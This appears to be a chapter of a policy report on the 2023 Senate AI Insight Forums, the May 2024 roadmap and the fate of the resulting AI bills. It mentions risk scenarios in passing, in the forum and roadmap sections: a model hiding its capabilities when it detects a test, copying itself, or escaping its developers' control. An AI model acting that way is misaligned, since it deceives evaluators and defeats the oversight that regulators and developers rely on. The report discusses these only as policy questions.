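In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) argued that dealing with present harms first would also help with future risks. She wanted a law that required companies to test their systems and report the results, and that protected people's option not to use a system that failed. Such a law could apply to an unfair benefits system now and to something more dangerous later. Her best example was research on whether AI could help people create poisons and biological weapons. By testing the models, the researchers had learned more about what the models could do and how they might threaten people's safety.

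Testers can find out whether a model gives useful help with a poison, so this example doesn't fit Haven's other claim, that hypothetical AI threats are "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Her description fits better for the prediction that a future superintelligence will escape human control, which nobody can test directly yet. Checking a hiring tool for racial bias wouldn't reveal whether another model could copy itself, so any testing law Congress passed would have to require both kinds of test.

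Haven also thought that AI researchers defined alignment too narrowly. A system can do what its developer wants and still be bad for society if the developer wants the wrong thing. Her concern was close to Bengio's about power, but she focused more on what companies and governments were already doing. She wanted Congress to require developers to consult communities throughout a system's life, even if that sometimes meant putting democratic decisions ahead of business interests.

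Fidutam, Bell's organisation, described near-term versus long-term risks as a "false choice" in its *AI Insight Forum Statement*. It worked on present harms but also consulted the Future of Life Institute about AGI. One of Fidutam's main concerns was "digital sweatshops", where people in poor communities do the repetitive work behind large AI models for little or no pay. It also criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Fidutam argued that the movement's wealthy supporters in technology were diverting money and attention from groups working on algorithmic injustice.

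Fidutam went too far in claiming that fixing problems such as biased policing software would "invariably" help make AI serve people. Fixing them might give regulators experience they could use later, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to control a system more intelligent than its makers. Bell told Miller that the guests disagreed strongly about whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario at all.

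In *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, Cummings (2023) focused on what she called "data trauma", in which records of past injustice against a community become data for algorithms that then deny it services or put it under surveillance. She wanted the people affected and experts from more fields to take part in audits, which could reveal harm that an error rate doesn't capture. But she didn't explain how an auditor would measure trauma or how much of it should keep a system off the market.

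Ballantyne's views are harder to establish. Senator Schumer's office published statements from 15 of the 17 guests, all but Ballantyne and Chang, and Miller didn't report what either said. Bell recalled many people arguing that dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. Ballantyne may well have been among them, since the AFL-CIO's president had told the first forum that better conditions for the workers who check AI would make it more reliable.

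### Did the answers follow the money?

Russell told Miller that several guests gave a p(doom) of zero, and that those guests matched "almost perfectly" the ones with a financial interest. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk.

Nobody published a list of the answers, so his claim can't be fully checked, but the written statements offer some support. Ng and Casado both invested in AI companies and both dismissed the danger, although Ng put the risk at 1 in 10 million rather than zero. Kaplan and Mądry fit the claim less well, because their employers had at least as much money at stake, yet both men took catastrophic risk seriously. Omaar was also a sceptic, but he worked for a think tank rather than an AI company.

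Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that money had changed anyone's mind, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. Ng pointed out that the other side had incentives too. By warning of dangers, non-profits can raise money and individuals can earn speaking fees. These accusations may be true of some people on both sides, but they don't help a senator decide whether an advanced AI could escape control.

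Russell's better argument was that the sceptics would be entitled to dismiss the risk if they knew how to control such a system, but nobody in the room claimed to know. A sceptic could answer that the problem was too distant to need solving yet, and some guests doubted that AGI would arrive soon. That answer is harder to defend now because AI has improved so much since 2023.

### The charge of regulatory capture

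Ng also accused large companies of spreading fear to get licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" and keep out new competitors. Casado expected the biggest companies to exploit such rules at the expense of startups. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly shut this theory down. They apparently didn't say how, so it's unclear whether anyone rebutted the charge or the guests simply rejected it.

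The theory is a weak explanation of why people at this forum wanted regulation. The guests who proposed government approval for advanced systems, Bourgon, Bengio and Russell, were not selling AI models and had no market to protect. Kaplan and Mądry, who worked for the companies that might have benefited, didn't ask for licences in their statements.

Sam Altman had asked for licences in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). If OpenAI had mainly wanted licences to keep competitors out, it would have had good reason to continue supporting them. Altman may have supported regulation when it seemed likely and opposed it when a different party was in power, which would be opportunistic but different from the plan Ng described.

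Ng and Casado had a stronger argument about the effects of licensing, because even a sincere proposal can help large companies, as IBM's chief executive had warned at the first forum. Bengio suggested lighter controls for systems that used less computing power, which would spare most small companies. A startup that wanted to build the most powerful models would still face the full cost of complying. That may be unavoidable, since a dangerous model is no safer when a small company builds it.

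Casado also had an interest in the outcome, because his firm invested in the startups he wanted to protect. He later campaigned against California's bill on catastrophic risks, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Brice (2024) called his campaign "a winning crusade" in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*.

### Schumer's account of the meeting

According to Axios, Schumer told reporters afterwards that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he described the guests' approach as calmer than the public warnings, while attendees described a clear divide over how serious the risks were. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can disagree deeply but calmly. Omaar told Miller that the discussion was "constructive".

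Guests' views of existing systems may also have reassured Schumer. Even Bourgon wrote that AI did not pose an existential threat in 2023, but he expected that to change soon and thought the country should start preparing immediately.

Young told the Washington Examiner that there were many gradations between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", and that he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. Kaplan's safety levels and Mądry's thresholds were early attempts at this. Some guests wished they had had more time to discuss solutions. An hour divided equally among 17 people gives each about three and a half minutes, with no time left for the senators to speak.

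At the end, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points that he thought everyone could agree on:

1. AI could bring enormous benefits, but it posed both immediate and long-term risks if nobody kept it in check.
2. Competition among open-source developers could improve safety and security controls, but only if the leading companies took a more modular and open approach.
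3. The country had to create and enforce guardrails against a race to the bottom, covering bias and disinformation as well as long-term risks.
4. Alignment research was essential to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help make sure it happened quickly and in the United States.

The participants probably didn't all agree about open-source competition. Bengio had written that releasing the most capable models openly could lead to catastrophe, and Russell thought open models greatly increased the risks. Schumer's view on this was closer to Ng's and Casado's.

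He was firmer about guardrails than he had been two hours earlier, when he asked which ones, "if any", the country needed. But he didn't say who would enforce them, or mention licences, off-switches or making developers prove their systems were safe. Alignment research was the easiest item on his list for Congress to support, because it needed public money and imposed no new duties on companies.

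## What the May 2024 roadmap gave each camp

On May 15, 2024, five months after the last forum, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The recommendations take up only 16 of its 31 pages. Most of the rest is the guest list and the senators' summaries of the forums.

The four senators wrote recommendations, mostly addressed to Senate committees, rather than a draft law. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) pointed out in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the senators, unlike the European Union, didn't even contemplate a comprehensive law. The recommendations fall under eight headings that match the second to ninth forums, so it is fairly easy to compare what each camp asked for with what the senators wrote.

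### Money for research and defence

The innovation camp got the roadmap's first section and its only large figure. The senators wanted the government to reach at least $32 billion a year in non-defence AI spending "as soon as possible".

The $32 billion figure comes from the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021, its *Accelerating AI Innovation* advised Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached that amount in the 2026 fiscal year. The government had spent just under $1 billion in 2020. The commission noted that $32 billion would put AI close to biomedical research, for which the National Institutes of Health received $41 billion in 2020. The comparison indicates how important the commissioners thought AI was, but it isn't an estimate of what any particular set of projects would cost.

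The senators wanted money for research at the science agencies, the parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had not yet fully funded, prizes to encourage ambitious research, and a national computing resource for researchers, which both John Doerr and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had supported. Their list also included the new AI Safety Institute, so some of the money would have gone to testing models for dangers. But they didn't give an amount for any item. The blogger thezvi, in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, complained that they seemed to have taken a total from elsewhere and then written a wish list without a budget.

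The same post quotes a *Wall Street Journal* editorial that called the plan a "pork barrel". The newspaper cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that private investment in American AI would reach $82 billion the following year, and asked why the industry needed a subsidy. For basic research, a reasonable answer is that companies spend too little on it because others get much of the benefit, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. This argument is weaker for the items meant to help businesses adopt AI, since those businesses would keep most of the benefit.

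To reach the target sooner, the senators asked for emergency appropriations, which Congress can exempt from its usual spending limits. Schumer described a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding" in his speech that day, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. The roadmap has an annual target and asks for emergency money to fill the gap between existing spending and that target, although Schumer's phrase sounds like a single payment. CSIS estimated that even in the 2025 fiscal year, the government invested only about $3.3 billion, when the commission's schedule called for $16 billion.

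The roadmap has a separate list for defence, again without amounts. Schumer said a similar sum could go to defence, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). That would be about four times what Alex Karp of Palantir had asked for in December. The senators wanted more AI money for DARPA, software for autonomous military vehicles and weapons, and a network to connect the armed forces' sensors and commanders. They also wanted the Pentagon to build up its own computing power and expert staff, which is close to what the union president Matthew Biggs had recommended.

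The civil-liberties groups at the national-security forum got much less. The senators asked committees to assess whether parts of the Pentagon's policy on fully autonomous weapons should become law, but did not address the ACLU's complaint that security agencies were exempt from the government's AI safeguards.

Some of the investors' other requests also got a weak response. On skilled immigration, the senators only encouraged committees to "consider legislation". Doerr had asked Congress not to tighten antitrust rules, but the senators didn't mention antitrust. They expressed concern about "consolidation" in only one industry in the roadmap, journalism.

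### Existing law, privacy and "some have concerns"

In the section on high-impact uses, the senators wrote that they believed existing laws, including those on consumer protection and civil rights, "need to consistently and effectively apply to AI systems". They wanted committees to look for gaps in those laws and fill them "as needed". Committees were also to make sure that regulators can get the information they need for enforcement and, "if necessary", to put case-by-case requirements such as testing or explanations on high-risk uses.

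The roadmap is closer to Jennifer Huddleston's approach than to Damon Hewitt's. Huddleston wanted Congress to check existing law before writing new laws, while Hewitt wanted to require every developer to test for discrimination before and after release. Arvind Narayanan could claim a partial success, because he had asked for more authority for existing regulators.

Cynthia Rudin could claim a smaller win. The senators wrote that opaque systems "may be unacceptable" where American law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. Rudin's rule would have covered all high-stakes decisions, whatever the law already required. Under the senators' version, a lender that has to explain why it refused a loan might have to give up an opaque model, but a hospital probably wouldn't have to give up an opaque sepsis tool.

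In the sentence that most angered civil-rights groups, the senators acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", including unintended bias. A practice has a disparate impact when it appears neutral but burdens a protected group more than others. The senators responded by encouraging committees to explore how AI might affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively".

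This is a strange way to describe something that can already be illegal in American housing and employment. Guests at the fourth forum had given the senators specific examples, such as the Optum product that gave Black patients lower priority than equally sick white ones. Schumer plainly didn't think only "some" people had concerns. On the day the roadmap came out, he told the Senate that many big AI systems "have bias built into them". That statement isn't in the roadmap, which two Republicans also had to sign.

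In a statement to Tech Policy Press, Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Word counts are a crude measure, since a single sentence could have created a strong duty to test for bias, but the roadmap contains no such sentence.

Some thought the section would have little effect, but thezvi, who worries mainly about extinction, warned AI companies that strict enforcement of discrimination and disclosure law could cost them far more than rules aimed at the most powerful models. That is plausible, but it depends on regulators enforcing existing laws, which they could have done without a roadmap.

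Privacy was the present-harms camp's best result. The senators wrote that they support "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and said it should address limits on how much data companies collect, security, consumers' rights over their data, consent and disclosure, and data brokers. They left out the civil-rights protections that Chris Lewis had wanted and the right to sue that Hewitt had wanted. They also didn't endorse a bill, although Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had recently proposed one. Industry support for a privacy law probably helped. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, told Roll Call that it welcomed this part of the roadmap.

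The roadmap's wording is softer on most other subjects from the autumn forums. The senators asked committees to "consider whether there is a need" for clearer liability standards and to investigate AI in housing while "recognizing the utility of existing laws". They were firmer on sexual images of children, asking committees to develop legislation that covers AI-generated ones. They didn't mention facial recognition, even though discussion of Hoan Ton-That's software had taken up much of the fourth forum.

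### Consultation for workers

The unions had wanted power over how employers use AI. The senators encouraged "efforts to ensure" that unions, employers and others "are consulted" as companies develop and deploy AI. Frazier (2024) noted in *The Road to Regulating AI* that the senators didn't specify how any of this would work.

The roadmap does not cover collective bargaining, workplace monitoring or a nurse's right to override software. The word "surveillance" appears only in a paragraph about digital trade and the flow of information across borders.

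Retraining got more support, as it had at the workforce forum. The senators encouraged legislation to train workers, possibly with incentives for employers and for people who retrain at community colleges. They also asked for a policy framework in case general-purpose AI displaces people on a large scale. Anton Korinek had asked for something similar, but he wanted a detailed plan within a year, and the senators set no deadline.

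They were also "encouraged by" the Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act. It would authorise the Bureau of Labor Statistics to measure how many jobs automation eliminates and creates, and how the skills employers want are changing. A new board would advise the Labor Department on training. Better figures would help settle the argument between Robert Atkinson and Daron Acemoglu, but they wouldn't restrict what employers do.

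The roadmap also made no firm commitment to performers or journalists. The actors' union had asked for a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, and the senators told committees to consider whether such a law was needed, "consistent with First Amendment principles". That qualification had been the film studios' main demand. The senators recognised the concerns of journalists and other creators but wrote only that committees "may wish to examine" them, which is a very weak recommendation.

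### What happened to the doomsday session

In December 2023, the eighth forum was called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", according to the heading on Haven's (2023) statement. In the roadmap, its title was "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", without the words "alignment" and "doomsday".

The roadmap's introduction mentions "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios", and its appendix notes that guests disagreed about "catastrophic and existential risks", but the recommendations use neither phrase. Roll Call reported that the senators made no mention of extinction risks, which is true only of the word "extinction". The omission of alignment research is more surprising, because Schumer had called it essential in December. The senators call for research on the risks of AI capabilities and on topics such as explainability, which could include alignment, but they never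 name the field.

The section's main idea is a capabilities-based risk regime, meaning rules that depend on what a model can do. The senators had also heard proposals to regulate models by size or computing power, or by use. IBM and Andrew Ng had argued for regulating uses, so the focus on capabilities was a real but tentative gain for the catastrophic-risk camp.

But it makes the regime depend on good tests. A model might have a dangerous ability that nobody tested for, or hide what it can do when it detects a test. The senators partly allowed for this by wanting committees to explore substitutes where tests can't measure capabilities directly. Computing power is the obvious candidate. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University, told Frazier that the roadmap was right to focus on capabilities instead of such substitutes. Her description fits the long-term aim better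 than the interim plan.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe. The senators instead encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fail to meet "industry standards", which the industry would presumably write. They also asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when the law should require an evaluation before release, leaving Congress to decide later whether to require any. The senators didn't mention licences, a new regulator or an off-switch.

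The paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, is in the national-security section, just before one about using AI to deal with space debris, but its requests are direct. The senators noted that people don't agree on what AGI is or when anyone will have achieved it. They asked committees to define it with experts' help, assess how likely it is and how serious the risks would be, and develop a policy based on the answers. Hodan Omaar, one of the sceptics, had also asked for a definition.

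But its position affects how a reader understands the danger. The page before it covers monitoring adversaries' progress towards AGI. Bengio and Malo Bourgon feared that an American company might lose control of its own system, a possibility the national-security section doesn't describe.

The same section contains some of the most drastic ideas in the roadmap. The senators wanted a framework for deciding when, "or if", to put export controls on powerful AI systems, and asked committees to study security mechanisms built into advanced chips. Bourgon had wanted a registry of such chips. The senators also wanted to know when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons information. Nobody could legally publish a classified model for download, so classification would restrict open models much more than anything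 in the section on AI risks. But classification is aimed at theft and foreign misuse, and a classified system could still escape its developers' control.

### "Supports" and "encourages"

None of this bound anyone. A roadmap isn't a bill, and four senators can't order a committee to act. Even so, the wording shows how far the four were willing to go, and there are roughly four levels of it:

- The senators themselves "support" something. They used this for defence funding, a privacy law and a study of gaps in financial regulation.
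- They encourage committees to develop legislation. Examples include worker training, accurate data in financial companies' AI models, and research on AI risks.
- They encourage committees to consider, explore or investigate a subject. The risk regime, skilled immigration and AI in housing are at this level.
- They ask whether there is a need for anything, or acknowledge that other people are worried. This is where liability, performers' likenesses and disparate impact ended up.

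A committee can satisfy a third-level request by briefly discussing a proposal and rejecting it, and a fourth-level request by replying that no action is needed. The senators never stated their own support for anything in the sections on the workforce and AI risks, so the unions and the catastrophic-risk camp got only the lower three levels.

It is easier to check whether Congress met the roadmap's spending request than whether senators kept their commitment to a privacy law, even though the request sounds weaker. The senators only encouraged the executive branch and the Appropriations Committee to "continue assessing" how to meet AI's funding needs, but the request includes an amount, a list of priorities and one committee responsible for it. They supported "a strong comprehensive" privacy law without saying which bill they meant, so it is harder to hold them to it.

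In *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) sorted the roadmap's recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. They put the AGI paragraph under further study. The only item from the section on AI risks that they listed under new legislation was the one about research.

The six bills that the senators cited by number would create the computing resource for researchers, set up prize competitions (two bills), let small businesses use federal loans for software, measure automation, and review financial regulation. None of the provisions that the senators endorsed would have put a new duty on an AI company. They didn't cite Schatz and Kennedy's bill on labelling AI-generated content, though it also had support from both parties.

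### How the camps reacted

Industry was pleased with the roadmap. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". Tech Policy Press reported that Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was glad it contained no "scaremongering" and no call for a single AI regulator. Omaar, quoted in the same article, thought the senators had learned from Europe's mistakes, but wanted a plan to get businesses and government to use more AI as well as develop it.

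Most civil-rights groups were disappointed. Hewitt told Tech Policy Press that the roadmap was more like a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement". Cody Venzke of the ACLU quoted the sentence about disparate impact and replied, "This is not enough." Venzke wanted people to know when AI makes decisions about them, and a law requiring audits and the withdrawal of systems whose harms can't be fixed. Venkatasubramanian, who had supported the research funding, wondered whether the senators had used ChatGPT to write the roadmap. He objected that they had chosen narrow technical projects after many guests had asked for research on AI's effects on society.

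A few responses were kinder. Maya Wiley called the roadmap "a first small step" in a statement, though she told Roll Call it was "scant on details". Lewis welcomed its attention to existing harms, including bias, and its support for a privacy law, but regretted that it had no plan for a specialist regulator or for keeping the largest companies from dominating AI. Patrick Gaspard also stressed the privacy law in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*.

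The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, was the harshest critic, calling the forums a "stalling tactic" and the proposals "no substitute for enforceable law". It also feared that the $32 billion would strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure. By contrast, the National Security Commission on AI had wanted public money because too few organisations controlled AI research. Which of them is right depends largely on who supplies the computers. If researchers spend their grants renting computing power from the biggest cloud companies, much of the money will go to those companies.

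On May 20, AI Now and 12 other groups published a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). They declined to analyse the roadmap in depth because they thought it "futile" to engage with the product of an industry-driven process. Instead they set out 11 areas for legislation, including racial justice, immigration, competition, poverty and climate change, and linked to 206 sources of evidence. On labour, they asked for workers to have "a decision-making position on AI", which goes well beyond consultation. Counting the supporters who signed it, 53 organisations and advocates backed the report, according to EPIC (2024), a privacy group that contributed to it.

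The shadow report is persuasive about how little the senators had committed to, but it overstates some of its criticisms of the forums. It says that 41 percent of participants at the nine forums had ties to the technology industry. That matches Miller's count for the first six, 44 of 108, so the report may have applied a partial figure to the whole series. It also says that the high-impact forum had no critics of law-enforcement technology, but Narayanan's statement for that forum attacked the tools that courts use to predict reoffending. Finally, it says that the environment was left out entirely. The senators asked for data on data centres' energy use and for action on AI's rising demand for electricity, although their concern was costs and competition with China, not the climate.

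It's harder to say what the unions thought. None of the 20 statements that Tech Policy Press collected came from a union, and no union contributed to the shadow report or signed it. Unions may well have commented elsewhere. Wiley gave them some support, welcoming the idea that workers deserve a say and adding that workers and their unions should be "front and center".

Organisations concerned with catastrophic risk disagreed about the roadmap. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute applauded the senators for recognising the risks from AGI, but asked for regulation "as soon as possible" and complained that the United States was far behind Europe. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, called the roadmap "an important step forward". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere*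 (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination". His organisation had already published a model bill for a government office that would monitor dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene.

Thezvi and Green-Lowe were partly judging different things. Thezvi found it "hard not to consider this a win" because most of the camp's ideas appeared somewhere in the roadmap, at least as subjects to investigate. Green-Lowe was looking for duties, and the roadmap contained none.

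Sceptics of catastrophic risk were just as divided. According to thezvi, Tyler Cowen cited the roadmap as evidence that the AI safety movement was finished. Matt Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, complained to Tech Policy Press that the roadmap had several provisions about "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", citing the export controls and the idea of classifying AI systems. People could read the 16-page document in opposite ways because the senators settled few of the many subjects they raised.

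### The senators' defence

Schumer responded to the critics that the working group had never meant to write the laws. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he told the Senate. The week before, he had described committees "concretizing" the roadmap into bills, as FedScoop's *Schumer says AI roadmap coming soon from Senate working group* reported. According to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024), he didn't want one big package because bills that were ready would have to wait for the rest. He hoped to pass some bills by the end of the year. Young was more cautious. When asked that month whether Congress would pass a big AI bill, he answered, "Not in the really near term," The Washington Times (2024) reported.

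Rumman Chowdhury, a guest at the first forum, partly accepted this defence. She told Roll Call that the roadmap was only a guidance document from a bipartisan group in an election year, and that specific legislation had been unlikely. But she thought the senators could have dealt with more specific problems, such as AI in criminal justice and apps that track women's health.

The defence is a fair explanation of why the roadmap has no legislative text. Committee chairs guard their territory, and a finished bill from four colleagues might have annoyed the people whose votes it needed. But the defence doesn't explain why some requests got so much more detail than others. The senators told the Appropriations Committee how many billions to aim for. They could also have told the committees responsible for housing and employment to require discrimination testing, and still left the legislating to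 them.

A more likely explanation is that the four agreed on spending but not on regulation. Schumer stressed that all four, including the two Republicans, backed the $32 billion. They could all accept the word "consider" on the points where they disagreed.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy had objected to the closed doors in June 2023, wrote after the 2026 midterm elections that the roadmap had emphasised new funding and said little about guardrails (*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, 2026). The roadmap did mention many possible guardrails, but almost always as something for a committee to consider. The table gives the senators' response to each camp's main requests.

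| Camp | Main request | Roadmap wording | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | More public money for AI research | At least $32 billion a year, "as soon as possible" | Strong: a figure, priorities and a named committee |
| Innovation | More military AI | "Supports funding" for defence in any emergency AI spending | Strong, though without an amount |
| Present harms | A national privacy law | "Supports a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" | Fairly strong: a list of contents, but no bill |
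| Present harms | Compulsory testing for discrimination | "Some have concerns"; committees should "explore" different effects | Very weak |
| Unions | Bargaining over whether and how employers use AI | Unions and others "are consulted" | Weak: no bargaining rights |
| Unions | A federal right in a performer's voice and likeness | "Consider whether there is a need for legislation" | Very weak |
| Catastrophic risk | Licences, or proof of safety before release | A framework for when to require evaluation before release | Weak: no licences, and the decision on testing comes later |
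| Catastrophic risk | Preparation for AGI | Define AGI, assess its likelihood and risks, then develop a policy | Moderate: a clear task, but no deadline |

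## Why few laws followed

By the end of 2024, members of Congress had written more than 120 AI bills, according to Dowdall's *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*. Hardly any became law, and the provisions that did were mostly about the armed forces.

### What happened to the main bills

Amy Klobuchar's election bills were already in progress when the roadmap came out on May 15, 2024. That day, the Senate Rules Committee approved three of them. The Tech Oversight Project (2024), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, reported that a bill to help election officials prepare for AI passed unanimously and the other two passed 9–2. One of those two would have banned deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, and the other would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements that AI had substantially generated.

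On July 31 Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass these two bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected to both. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024), Fischer called the ban "overly broad" and said its vague terms would chill protected speech. Klobuchar pointed out that it exempted parody, satire and news reports, and that Josh Hawley was its lead Republican sponsor.

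The disclaimer bill exempted minor changes such as cropping, which addressed much of Jennifer Huddleston's complaint at the fifth forum about labels on harmless edits. Fischer still objected to the bill because it resembled disclosure bills that had already failed, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024).

The Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills the same day. It voted 19–7 for the CREATE AI Act, which would have set up the computing resource for researchers that the roadmap endorsed (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The committee also approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote. That bill would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis and directed it to write voluntary standards.

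Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act. But the committee adopted an amendment from Ted Cruz of Texas, its senior Republican. The amendment would have required the president to stop federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI developers should assess their systems for disparate impact. With that amendment, a bill that could help with catastrophic risk would have set back the civil-rights groups' main request.

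Neither bill reached a vote in the full Senate that year. The table shows how far these and the other main bills got.

| Bill | Main purpose | Furthest point by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI material about federal candidates | Committee approval, May 2024; Fischer blocked passage in July |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Disclaimers on AI-generated political advertisements | The same |
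| CREATE AI Act | Computing resource for researchers | Committee approval, July 2024 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Permanent AI Safety Institute | Committee approval, July 2024 |
| American Privacy Rights Act | National privacy law | Senate committee hearing, July 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act | Federal right in a person's voice and likeness | Unanimous committee approval, June 2026 |
| AI Advancement Act (S. 3050) | Reports, and rewards for finding flaws in military AI | Introduced October 2023; parts became law in a defence act |
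| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Government review of the most advanced models | Introduced December 2024 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal of intimate images published without consent | Became law, May 2025 |

The NO FAKES Act lasted longest. Its sponsors produced four versions in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the latest one on June 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Three Republicans still raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026). The film studios had made the same objection at the seventh forum.

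AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after the introduction of S. 3050, the four hosts' own bill. The bill repeated amendments that the four had already put into the Senate's defence bill in July 2023, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA* reported. At least two of those amendments, rewards for people who find security flaws and a study of weaknesses in military AI, became law that December without S. 3050.

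The catastrophic-risk camp's strongest bill came too late to pass. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators wrote to the four hosts proposing federal oversight of the most advanced models, according to Akin Gump's *Bipartisan Senators Release Framework For Mitigating Extreme AI Risk* (2024). They and Maggie Hassan turned the proposal into the US Senate's *S. 5616* (2024). Romney, who was about to retire, introduced it on December 19, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

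The bill would have created a safety office in the Commerce Department with 90 days to review a new model's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers that broke the rules would have faced penalties, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Of these bills, it came closest to what Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had asked for. But they wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, while the office would have presumed that a model should be approved. The sponsors were concerned about terrorists and foreign adversaries misusing AI, not about a system escaping human control.

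### The year-end package

Schumer's last chance to pass AI bills as majority leader was to attach them to must-pass legislation. He and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, spent months negotiating a package. By early November they were focusing on research bills, including the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. Axios (2024) wrote that bias, disinformation, copyright and job losses were "next year's problems".

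Dowdall reported that the talks had failed by the first week of December, and the defence bill's final text left out many of the AI bills. A second opportunity came on December 17, when House leaders included the TAKE IT DOWN Act in a bill to keep the government funded. Elon Musk and Donald Trump, then president-elect, opposed the bill. Johnson's second version dropped the AI measures, according to Axios (2024), but the House rejected it. Congress then passed a third version, also without them, Tech Policy Press reported. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had passed the Senate unanimously two weeks before the House leaders' first version, failed that month because of an unrelated fight over spending.

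### What did pass

The defence act for the 2024 fiscal year became law on December 22, 2023, sixteen days after the last forum. Besides the study and the rewards for finding flaws, Congress told the Pentagon to hold a competition on detecting and watermarking AI-generated material, according to AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023). The forums can't have produced the hosts' provisions, because these were in the Senate's bill before the first forum.

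A year later, the next defence act authorised trials of AI software in military shipyards, depots and factories (Axios, 2024). The law firm Mintz (2024) concluded that the act's AI provisions did not substantially regulate the technology. The provisions fit the agenda of the ninth forum, where company heads had asked the Pentagon to buy more AI, but the forum may not have influenced them, because Congress was already putting AI into defence bills. In the defence act for 2026, Congress required intelligence agencies to track how safe, effective and fair their AI models are, according to Tech Policy Press. This requirement partly addresses the American Civil Liberties Union's complaint about exemptions for security agencies, though there is no sign that the complaint led to it.

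The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the main exception to the military pattern. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, after the new Congress passed it again. The act makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, including images made with AI. It is also the one AI bill that imposed a new duty on companies, requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. The roadmap had asked for legislation on AI-generated sexual images of children, so the forums may have helped a little. But Cruz, who wrote the bill with Klobuchar, did not follow the hosts' programme and did more than any other senator to stop the other AI bills.

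### Schumer's account

On December 10, 2024, Schumer told the Senate that the package had failed because Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after the November elections (Congressional Record, 2024). He said committees had reached significant compromises and were "feeling quite good" until the elections. He blamed a "handful" of senators, but not Young and Rounds.

Republican opposition helps explain what happened to the research bills. Cruz was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Axios (2024) reported that he and a few other Republicans had kept several measures out of must-pass legislation. They also had a good reason to wait, because their party would control the House, the Senate and the White House from January, and any bill they wrote then could be closer to what they wanted. Before the package collapsed, an analyst quoted in Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map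 might take GOP detour* (2024) said lawmakers might "hit pause" for this reason.

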